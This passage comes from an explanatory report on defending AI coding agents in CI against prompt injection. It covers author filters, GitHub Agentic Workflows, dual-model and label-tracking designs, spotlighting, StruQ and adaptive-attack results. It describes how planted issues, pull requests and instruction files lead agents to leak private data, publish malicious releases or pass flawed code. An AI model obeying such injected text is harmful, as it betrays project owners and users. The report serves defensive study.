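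Those ten results show that the training partly worked, since the models did treat a user's message and an operator's file differently. The problem was that a stranger had written the operator's file. Training models to follow the hierarchy better could make this attack more reliable, unless the model also judges what the instruction asks for or the harness stops giving a stranger's file the owner's authority.

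The hierarchy is also only a learned tendency, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can override its tag. A gateway that removes a comment avoids this problem because the model never receives the comment.

### Why projects rank by author anyway

A check on the author is easy to add because GitHub already has the information and the project needs only a line or two of configuration. The check works the same way whichever model the agent uses, and the wording of the text can't change the result because the check never interprets it.

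*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, compares filtering by author with filtering for suspicious wording. Attackers can evade a wording filter by rephrasing an instruction, splitting it across several fields or surrounding it with harmless text. Maintainers have to keep deciding how strict to make the filter, because a stricter one also removes more honest comments. An author filter doesn't depend on wording, and in GitInject it was the only single defence that stopped all nine attacks.

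For many jobs, an agent loses little by limiting whose text it reads or obeys. An agent that prepares release notes from merged changes doesn't need to read strangers' comments, and an agent that fixes bugs when a maintainer asks doesn't need to take requests from anyone else.

GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will treat the attacker's comments as approved. The filter also can't stop an agent from leaking one repository's contents into another, because GitHub tracks where private data came from but doesn't yet enforce limits on where it can go.

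### When the account isn't the author

GitHub records which account posted a text, but the account's owner may not have written it. Suppose a user emails an error message to the date library's volunteers, and one of them pastes it into a new issue. GitHub lists the volunteer as the author, so an author filter accepts the whole message. Software maintainers routinely copy strangers' words from emails, chat rooms and other projects' bug reports, and it isn't careless of the volunteer to do the same.

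A single page can also combine the work of several people. A maintainer may quote a stranger's comment in a reply, or accept a stranger's correction to the project's documentation. The filter can remove comments that strangers post themselves, but it misses their words once a maintainer has quoted or accepted them. Removing comments may also make a discussion harder to understand, because the agent sees the maintainer's answers without the questions.

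The person who starts an agent may not have written the text it reads, as in the Copilot demonstration in *Comment And Control*. GitHub now filters out hidden characters, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that the agent ignores comments from people without write permission. But the agent still has to read the issue it is assigned, whoever wrote it.

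Bots create a similar problem. GitHub's list of trusted bots includes Dependabot and Copilot, so the filter gives their text the same trust level as a maintainer's. A Dependabot pull request usually quotes the release notes of the package it updates, and somebody outside the project wrote those notes. Copilot may write a pull request's description after reading a stranger's issue. If a second agent then reviews that pull request, the filter treats the description as trusted even though the stranger's text influenced it.

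A merged file, no matter who wrote it, has the highest level, above even a maintainer's own comments. GitHub ranks it there because a maintainer has reviewed it. This makes sense for code, but the maintainer may have read a paragraph in the documentation as advice for people, without considering how an agent would interpret it. If a newcomer added a line to AGENTS.md and the two volunteers merged it, the agent would treat the line as the owners' guidance on every later run, and an author filter would let it through.

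The main difficulty is that trust in a person covers only what that person means to say. A CI service could mostly rely on trust in a collaborator, because whoever pushed code was usually responsible for what it did. But maintainers quote and forward text without vouching for every sentence, and until recently they had no reason to do so.

### Who gets shut out

The filter's drawback is clearest in projects that want an agent to help with strangers' contributions. *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), from GitHub's own project for developing Agentic Workflows, recorded 439 occasions on which the filter withheld something from an agent. The withheld item was an issue in 430 of them, and the workflows affected were mostly for sorting issues. People outside the trusted group had written all the withheld items. The number of separate issues may be smaller, because an agent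 can request the same one repeatedly, but the filter was clearly hiding much of what these agents were supposed to sort.

GitHub expects maintainers to adjust the minimum for such jobs. In GitHub's example of a maintenance agent, the project lowers it to "unapproved" so that the agent can see issues from contributors and first-time contributors. This still excludes the many people who report bugs but have no recorded relationship with the project. To include them, the maintainers have to choose "none". GitHub suggests that level for detecting spam, and advises projects that use it not to apply the agent's output without review.

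For code review, GitHub Next recommends letting agents see only merged content. That protects an agent that improves existing code, but an agent restricted this way can't review a newcomer's pull request, which nobody has merged yet. Anthropic's example of an automatic review can't review newcomers' pull requests on public repositories either, because GitHub withholds the Claude key from pull requests that come from forks.

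CI services handled outsiders better than agents do. Travis CI and GitHub still ran tests on an outsider's pull request, but gave the run fewer privileges. Agents mostly don't serve outsiders at all, and a maintainer who wants them to has to give outsiders the same level of trust as colleagues.

### Asking a person before the agent acts

A project can let the agent read anything and have a person approve its actions, instead of deciding in advance whose text to trust. This is common when a developer runs an agent on their own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before it runs shell commands. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot for the terminal, asks before it changes files or runs commands that may be dangerous.

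In CI, nobody is watching the runner to answer such questions, so the approval usually comes after the agent has finished. By default, Claude Code Action saves its changes to a new branch and posts a link that a person has to click to open a pull request. Copilot opens the pull request itself, but workflows on it don't start until someone with write access approves them. The person who asked Copilot for the change can't approve the pull request, so a second person has to look at it.

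People who have seen many harmless requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. The tools also make it easy to turn the requests off. Copilot CLI has an option that allows everything, and GitHub notes that people who use its autopilot mode will typically give it full permissions.

In a test by OpenAI, few agent actions had to be refused. The company's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs approval for any action that would go beyond it. OpenAI built a reviewer model to take over these decisions and tested it in March 2026 on requests from its own staff. The model approved 99.1% of the actions that needed approval. Counting the actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that roughly one action in 13 needed approval.

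A model made these decisions, so they don't show how carefully people read the requests. But a person who made the same decisions would refuse fewer than one request in a hundred, and would have to stay alert through all the others. The figures are also little help in judging attacks, because OpenAI says its internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations to measure safety. It tested safety separately, on artificial cases.

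Approving a newcomer's build is easier in several ways than approving an agent's action. The maintainer decides once per commit and can read the whole change before any of it runs. When the build does run, it normally has a read-only token and no secrets, so a mistake is unlikely to do much damage. An agent asks for approval in the middle of its work, perhaps many times. By then it has already read the stranger's text, which may have influenced both the action and the agent's explanation of why it is necessary. The actions that need approval are also the ones that go beyond the agent's usual limits, so a mistake can do more damage.

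A harmful action may not look unusual, either. In Noma's demonstration, the agent posted a comment, as it was set up to do. To refuse the comment, a person would have had to recognise that its text came from a private repository. If a stranger's text makes a review agent overlook a flaw, the maintainer sees only a favourable review and has no action to refuse.

Both kinds of approval work better when there are fewer requests. This is partly why Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which lets Claude Code work within fixed boundaries without asking each time. OpenAI also lets administrators set limits on Codex that users can't override, even when tired. People then have to decide only on the few actions that cross those limits, so they are more likely to read each request.

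## Does it help to limit an agent's authority while it reads untrusted text?

Filtering text by author keeps strangers' text away from an agent, which makes the agent less useful to a public project. A project can instead let the agent read everything but limit what it can do. GitHub made this choice for code when it began testing pull requests from forks without giving the tests access to secrets.

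### A familiar rule in new words

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, look up something private and pass it on. One of his examples was GitHub's connector for AI agents, which could read public issues, look inside private repositories and open pull requests. Vendors usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the data took out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several sources. There are also many such routes, and even loading an image or offering a link can leak data.

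Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a broader version, in which an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be subject to human supervision or some other reliable check.

Both rules repeat a lesson CI operators had already learned about pwn requests. In a pwn request, the stranger's code is the untrusted input, the secrets are the private data, and the runner's network connection is the way out. The CI rule is to keep strangers' code away from secrets. It leaves out the network connection because runners nearly always have one.

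| Combination | Build system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and outside communication, nothing private | An ordinary test run for a fork's pull request | Meta's example of a research assistant that browses without the user's accounts |
| Private access and the power to act, no untrusted input | A release workflow that uses only reviewed code | Meta's example of an internal coding agent that reads only trusted authors' material |
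| Untrusted input and private access, no freedom to act | Rare, because runners usually have a network connection | Meta's example of a travel assistant that asks before each booking |
| All three | A pwn request | Noma's test workflow, which leaked a private file |

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's version because his own covers only data theft, while an agent that can change things can do other kinds of harm. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. In a later correction, quoted in a discussion of the article, Willison pointed out that this combination can cause harm even when the agent can't access anything private.

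The attack on elementary-data supports him, since the attacker needed only a write token to get a malicious release published. A maintainer could answer that the repository is a sensitive system, so a workflow with a write token already has all three properties. But then whether the workflow breaks the rule depends on how the maintainer classifies the token. GitHub's rule for forks is clearer, because it removes both the secrets and the write permission.

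### How Agentic Workflows divide the job

GitHub has built this separation into Agentic Workflows, its system for describing an agent's task in ordinary language. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released the system on 28 October for every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan.

According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse the channels it was allowed to use. They therefore put most of the limits outside the model. Before a workflow can run, a compiler turns the maintainers' description into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes what happens next:

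1. A preliminary job checks whether the person who triggered the run may do so. It also cleans the text of the event, for instance by removing links to sites that the maintainers haven't approved.
2. The agent reads the project with a read-only token. It works in a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and a firewall restricts which sites it can contact.
3. To change something, such as posting a comment, the agent submits a structured request. The system stores the request as an artifact and doesn't act on it yet.
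4. When the agent has finished, a detection job examines the stored requests and any proposed code. This job has no write permission and only decides whether the run may continue.
5. Separate jobs carry out the requests that pass. Each has only the permissions for its own kind of change, so the job that posts comments can't alter code.

Fixed filters also apply to the agent's requests. Maintainers list the kinds of change an agent may request and how many of each, for example at most three pull requests per run. These limits matter even when the agent has no access to secrets, because an agent under a stranger's influence could still flood the maintainers with pointless issues.

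The design closely follows the two-stage workflow.

| Agentic Workflows | Two-stage workflow | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads strangers' text with a read-only token | The first run executes a stranger's code with a read-only token | The agent has to use a model, which requires a key |
| The agent's requests go into an artifact | The test results go into an artifact | The requests have a fixed format |
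| A detection job and filters check the requests | The maintainers write their own checks | GitHub supplies the checks |
| Separate jobs make the changes | The second run makes the changes | Each job has permission for only one kind of change |

A fork's tests can usually run without any secret, but an agent needs a key to use its model. Google's triage agent had the key in its own environment, where a stranger's instructions could get the agent to copy it. In Agentic Workflows, a proxy in a separate container holds the key and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A gateway does the same for the GitHub credential, so the agent can use both credentials without having a copy to leak.

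A stranger could still use the agent to run up the owner's bill. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't reliably separate the agent's requests from those of other code in its container. By default, GitHub limits each run to 1,000 AI credits, or $10. That caps the loss from one issue but not from many, so GitHub also sets a default daily limit of 5,000 credits for each workflow.

GitHub's most useful improvement to the two-stage workflow may be that maintainers no longer have to write the privileged half themselves. Many older failures came from that half, for instance when a script pasted in text from an artifact without checking it. GitHub can now fix a mistake once in the shared code, though projects have to recompile their workflows to get some fixes.

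The detection job is harder to rely on because it reads output that a stranger may have influenced, and wording that misled the agent's model could also mislead the detector's. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and by default uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks. If it finds a threat or fails to finish, the default is to make no changes. Maintainers can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners. They can also require a person to approve the requests after the scan. GitHub enforces that approval outside the workflow's instructions, so nothing the agent writes can bypass it.

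### What the default settings leave out

GitHub now advertises Agentic Workflows as removing all three elements of the lethal trifecta. The container keeps private data from the agent, the author filter screens out untrusted content, and the firewall restricts outside communication. This is a fair description of the default settings on a public repository, but those settings also stop the agent from doing some of the jobs maintainers want it for.

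To sort everyone's issues, maintainers have to set the author filter to its weakest level. If the agent also needs to read other private repositories, they have to give it a token that allows this. The firewall doesn't prevent a leak through a public comment, because comments are one of the changes the agent may request. With those settings the agent has all three abilities again, as Levi showed with GitLost in July. According to Rojas, the general release added enclaves meant to prevent leaks between repositories.

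Maintainers can also bypass the separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission, or custom jobs that maintainers add. GitHub recommends the structured requests but supports these alternatives for projects that need them. A reviewer therefore has to read the compiled workflow to know whether the separation still applies.

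The defaults also exclude the contributors GitHub designed the two-stage workflow for. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, an agentic workflow triggered by a pull request doesn't run for forks unless the maintainers allow it, either for particular organisations or for everyone. The date library's two volunteers would have to change this setting before the agent could review a newcomer's code.

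### Planning before reading

In Agentic Workflows, one model both reads a stranger's text and decides which changes to request. Several research designs give these tasks to different models, so that the stranger's text can't affect the choice of actions.

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never processes untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software called an orchestrator connects them. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, the orchestrator stores it under a name such as "contact". The privileged model can then address a message to "contact", and the orchestrator fills in the real address just before sending it, so the privileged model never receives the address.

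This is close to the standard fix for workflow injection, in that an outsider's text doesn't change the privileged model's plan, just as it doesn't change the workflow's script under that fix.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops the idea further. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a program, which calls tools and uses the quarantined model to interpret their results. Text in those results can't alter the program, because the privileged model never receives it. Willison had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and thought CaMeL "finally bucks that trend".

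*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes both designs among six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the request itself is hostile |
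| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | The content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the untrusted text | The values that the program handles |
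| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after acting on it | The action taken before the deletion |

In one example, an assistant has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it sees any calendar entry, it decides to read the calendar and write to the boss's address. A hostile entry then can't add a recipient or another action, but it can change the email's text.

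Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower tasks, where developers know in advance which actions the agent will need. This advice suits CI better than it suits a personal assistant, because a workflow usually has one recurring job.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes how this separation limits the agent. A plan made before reading can't use anything the agent learns only by reading, unless the system lets the agent plan again or receive restricted feedback. Feedback makes the agent more flexible, but the reading model has to compress what it has seen into a form that is safe to pass on. It often can't pass on enough, so the agent completes fewer tasks or developers have to design the exchange separately for each task.

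### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model read some outside text, but it tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts the agent's actions accordingly. It labels every piece of data by how confidential it is and how far the agent can trust it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). This is similar to taint tracking in workflow files, except that FIDES does it while the agent is working.

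When the agent combines data, the result is labeled secret if any source is secret, and untrusted if any source is untrusted. A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read a document. Only people on both documents' lists may then read text based on the two. Before each consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy and decides whether to allow the action.

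A policy of this kind could have stopped the leak in GitLost. Everyone could read the public issue, but only the organisation's members could read the private file. A comment drawing on both would be labelled members-only, so the software would refuse to post it publicly. Rewording the request wouldn't help the attacker, because the software checks the labels and not the wording.

Simple labelling can leave an agent unable to do much, though, because once the planning model reads one stranger's comment, everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by a stranger. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but only when reading it would restrict what the agent can do next. If the planner needs a fact from the text, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format. A policy can then treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text.

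Costa and colleagues also define which tasks an agent can do without reading the data. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d. The task is "data independent" if a single sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d. Adding the label "new" to every issue is data independent, because the action is the same whatever the issue contains. Choosing between the labels "bug" and "question" depends on the issue's contents, so an agent that only passes variables around can't do it without some way to inspect them.

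With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark that served as one of the simulators in the GitInject study. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks worked against every planner they tested, including FIDES. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, though, FIDES's added machinery led it to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner.

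AgentDojo missed most of the attacks that succeeded in GitInject's live runs, so a perfect score on it is weak evidence for a defense that relies on a model's refusals, but better evidence for FIDES, whose rule doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. That rule still works only if the labels are right, and real runners contain things that a simulator omits. When GitHub's checkout component has saved a token to disk, for example, the policy protects the token only if the tool that reads the file labels it as secret.

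### The date library's issues, with two models

The volunteers could use the dual-model pattern to sort their issues. They want each new issue to get one of three labels ("bug", "feature" or "question") and a standard reply linking to the documentation for the date format the issue is about.

The privileged model receives only this request. It writes a plan that fetches the new issue, stores its text as a variable and queries the quarantined model twice about it. The first query has three permitted answers, one for each label. The second has one permitted answer for each date format the library supports, plus "none". The rest of the plan applies the chosen label and posts the matching reply, which the volunteers wrote.

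A stranger then opens an issue containing an instruction to publish the project's credentials. The quarantined model may well try to obey, but it has no tools or credentials, and the orchestrator rejects any answer that isn't on the list. The worst the stranger can achieve is the wrong label and a link to the wrong page. The volunteers don't need to predict how an attacker might phrase the instruction.

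If the volunteers also wanted a written summary of each issue, the protection would be much weaker. The orchestrator could post the summary without showing it to the privileged model, so the plan would still be safe. But the stranger could influence every word of the summary, and might use it to post a false warning about the library or a link to a malicious download under the project's name.

Fixing the bug described in an issue would be harder still. The privileged model can't choose which files to open or change until someone has read the report, because the choice depends on what is wrong. The volunteers could let one agent read the issue and write the fix without access to any secrets, then have a person review the proposed change. Agentic Workflows uses this arrangement, relying on limited authority because the plan can't be set in advance.

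### Work that needs both

Sometimes an agent needs private information to deal with a stranger's text. A company's support agent might have to compare a public bug report with private code, and the date library's calendar test needs a paid key to check a newcomer's change. Separation helps if the developers can divide the task so that only a small result passes between the parts. The calendar test can be divided this way, but an agent that has to explain to a stranger why private code failed needs both the code and the stranger's text.

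For such tasks, Meta recommends human approval, but concedes that this is awkward for agents that work in the background, such as those in CI. It also suggests changing the agent's abilities partway through a task. An agent could research a problem on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files. It then can't send the files out, but any hostile text it read on the web stays in its context and can still affect its work on the files.

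Starting a new session removes untrusted text only if the first session doesn't pass it on. If the first agent writes notes for the second, a stranger's instruction can survive in them, much as a poisoned file can survive in a cache. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore want to restrict an agent's output as well as its actions, so that the output can't manipulate another agent later.

### A valid answer can still be wrong

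A fixed format limits what a stranger can put into an answer but doesn't make the answer true. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a separate model examines each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. At most, a hostile file will be wrongly counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one. The risk is small when a wrong answer only misplaces a file, but much larger when an agent uses the answer to decide whether to trust a piece of code.

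Suppose the volunteers limit their review agent to two answers, "no problems found" and "needs attention". The agent has no access to secrets, can't merge anything and can't write its own comments. A stranger's pull request contains a subtle flaw and a description that leads the model to overlook it. The agent answers "no problems found", which passes every check on the answer's format and the agent's authority.

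The GitInject study showed that forbidding an agent to merge doesn't stop it from being misled when it reviews a change. Meta likewise says its rule isn't meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's response. FIDES could label the agent's verdict as untrusted because the agent read a stranger's text to reach it, but every honest verdict about a newcomer's change would get the same label.

Approving the agent's requests by hand wouldn't help, because the requests don't show what the agent overlooked. So one of the volunteers still has to read the code.

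## Can untrusted text be kept from acting as instructions?

Limiting an agent's authority reduces the harm a stranger's text can do, but the text can still mislead the agent. It would be safer if the text couldn't act as an instruction. The fix for workflow injection does this in the shell by passing an issue's title as a value instead of inserting it into the script. Researchers and AI companies have tried to build an equivalent for language models.

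### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is partly a warning to experienced web programmers. He finds that many of them assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, which they know well, so they may design a system that relies on a fix that doesn't exist.

A database treats instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query keeps them separate whatever the data contains. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such separation. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, mark the data, or train the model to give instructions priority over data. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that doesn't have one.

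Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Developers can make the confusion rarer and less harmful, but a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. GitHub already does roughly this with code when it tests a fork's pull request without secrets.

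Other researchers have been more hopeful about a fix. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) describe prompt injection as the latest case of an old mistake, sending commands and data over the same channel. Early telephone networks sent control tones over the line that carried the caller's voice, so callers who could produce the right tone got free calls. Phone companies eventually fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, and Chen and colleagues want a similar separation for models.

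### Marking the stranger's text

The simplest defence is to mark text that comes from outside so that the model can recognise it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the developer uses the prompt to explain the marking and tell the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

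- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the text with a special character, so the mark runs all the way through.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another representation, such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

The experiment used 1,000 specially created documents containing attacks that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. Without protection, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed about 60% of the attacks, and delimiters cut that rate by about half. In the summarising task, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

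Hines and colleagues don't recommend delimiters, because more effective methods are also easy to use. They also warn that an attacker who learns which delimiters a developer uses can insert the same ones. A public project's workflow file often contains the agent's prompt, so anyone can find the delimiters there. Datamarking is harder to imitate but doesn't suit source code, which is much of what an agent in CI reads. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. Encoding works for code, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes on encoded text. GPT-4 mostly handled it well, so the researchers recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

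Google tried a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by changing how the model splits an attack's trigger phrases into tokens. This suggests that the markers disrupt particular wordings more than they help the model keep track of where the text came from.

### A separate channel for data

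StruQ goes further than marking. The developer supplies the instructions and the data separately, and ordinary software called the front end joins them with separators that have their own reserved tokens. The front end also deletes anything in the data that imitates a separator. This fixes the main weakness of delimiters, which is that a stranger can forge them.

Up to this point, StruQ closely resembles a parameterised query. But a database uses the boundary to determine what to run, while StruQ's model still receives one sequence of tokens and has to learn what the separator means. Chen and colleagues trained it on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data. It learned to follow the original instruction and ignore the extra one. The instruction hierarchy extends this approach to more than two levels of priority.

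After the training, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks optimised by computer succeeded more often. One automated method's success rate fell from 97% against an unprotected Llama model to 9% against StruQ, while another's fell from 97% only to 58%. The model was about as useful as before, but Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

### Attackers who adapt

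Most of these results came from fixed sets of attacks, or from automated methods that nobody had adjusted to the defence. A real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves.

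The automated attacks repeatedly generated a text, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against four prompt-injection defences. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist injection when acting as an agent.

| Defence | Fixed or hand-written attacks | Adaptive attacks |
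|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Below 2% | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

The attacks that worked against the trained models mostly imitated the system's own messages. A front end that deletes forged separators still can't remove the official tone of these imitations. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style can override its tag.

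Separate detectors, which scan the input or output for signs of an attack, did little better. Three of the four failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the other failed against 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine business notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, which is also a reasonable view of the detection job in GitHub's Agentic Workflows.

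These attackers had advantages that a stranger on GitHub may lack. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power and often gave the attacking program detailed scores, to find out whether each defence could be broken, however much effort it took. But the people in the competition had limited information and feedback and still beat every defence they faced. In one subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

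The results also apply to particular defences on models from 2025 or earlier. They are strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed test, but they don't measure how often a current model fails after its developer has trained it against newer attacks. OpenAI, for instance, found a new class of attacks on its Atlas browser agent through internal testing, then trained a new model to resist them. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company still thought prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

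### The figures for 2026

AI companies publish some results of this kind in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the success of attacks varied greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

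Later models improved on coding tasks as well. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario.

Readers have disagreed about that card, though. Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be true if the model improved on some tests and got worse on others. The most relevant result for a maintainer is the one closest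 to the agent's job, which for a CI agent is usually the coding test.

In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, but it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against instructions that came directly from a user but 97.13% against those in outside content. If the second score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded. The second score is more relevant to a public project, because a stranger's issue or pull request is outside content.

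A developer's own tests may also miss attacks that others find. The security company PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but a successful attack still disproves any claim that a model can't fail.

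### Is a small failure rate good enough?

On one reading of these figures, the barrier is now strong enough for many uses. CI has benefited from imperfect barriers before. GitHub's approval rule made it unprofitable to mine cryptocurrency through other people's projects, though it was still possible. Attackers likewise have less reason to try an attack that nearly always fails, especially if success brings little. If the date library's agent only labels issues, a successful attack produces a wrong label, which a volunteer can correct in a few seconds.

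The other reading is that attackers will find any barrier's failures if they can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With GPT-6 Sol's apparent failure rate of 2.87%, this chance reaches 50% after 24 attempts. The attacker in the September 2026 campaign against workflows made 83 posts in 45 minutes. After that many attempts, the chance would be 91%.

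Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates what simple repetition achieves. At Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8% per attempt, it gives a chance above 99% after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Evidently, most attempts fail in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly. But the formula also leaves out what an attacker learns from each failure, which Nasr and colleagues showed can matter a lot.

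David C recommends that developers log an agent's activity, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed attempts may reveal it. Logging works less well for public projects. Aikido and Khan tested their attacks on copies of the workflows they studied, and a criminal could do the same. The project's own logs might then contain only the attempt that worked. A daily spending limit, like the one in Agentic Workflows, restricts how often strangers can start the real agent but has no effect on copies.

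The two readings differ mainly over how much harm one successful attack would do. An agent that mislabels one issue in 35 is still useful, but a single comment got a malicious version of elementary-data published within ten minutes. Maintainers who use parameterised queries don't have to estimate how many times somebody will try, because every attempt fails for the same reason. Nobody has shown this for any language model, so a published failure rate can justify letting an agent sort issues but not giving it the publishing key.

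### Instruction files from a reviewed branch

An agent's harness can load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md from the main branch, where the maintainers have reviewed them, and ignore the versions in a stranger's pull request. Jenkins has long done this with an outsider's Jenkinsfile, and GitHub does it with the workflow file for pull_request_target. The practice carries over fully from CI to agents because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets text.

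If a stranger sends the date library a pull request with an edited CLAUDE.md, under this rule the agent still takes its guidance from the volunteers' version. The stranger's version appears only among the changes under review, with no more authority than the rest of the pull request. The edit can still influence the agent, but the agent no longer receives it as an instruction from the volunteers.

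GitInject's results suggest that this rule would help a great deal with the models that obeyed only instruction files, but not with GPT-4o mini, which also obeyed descriptions. Isbarov and colleagues tested removing Markdown files, not this rule, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Unlike removal, loading the main branch's version still lets the agent read changes to the documentation.

As with Jenkins, the drawback is that if a newcomer proposes an improvement to the instruction file, the agent won't use it until the volunteers merge it, so nobody can try it out on the pull request itself. Agents could instead treat every instruction file as mere information. Isbarov and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose, since a project's conventions are useful only if the agent follows them.

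The rule also has to cover every file the agent treats as guidance. Loading CLAUDE.md from the main branch achieves little if that file just points to an AGENTS.md from the pull request. During Isbarov and colleagues' study, the set of trusted files grew from Markdown documents to include custom commands and tools written in Python and TypeScript.

Vendors choose which files their agents load, so they are in the best position to apply the rule. Isbarov and colleagues reported the confirmed vulnerabilities to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub, and the agreed disclosure period has ended. The researchers expect that vendors may stop their agents from reading such files from untrusted branches, but they don't name a vendor that has. Unless a vendor clearly documents otherwise, maintainers should assume that their agent will load whatever version of these files a stranger sends.

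### Where the comparison with code ends

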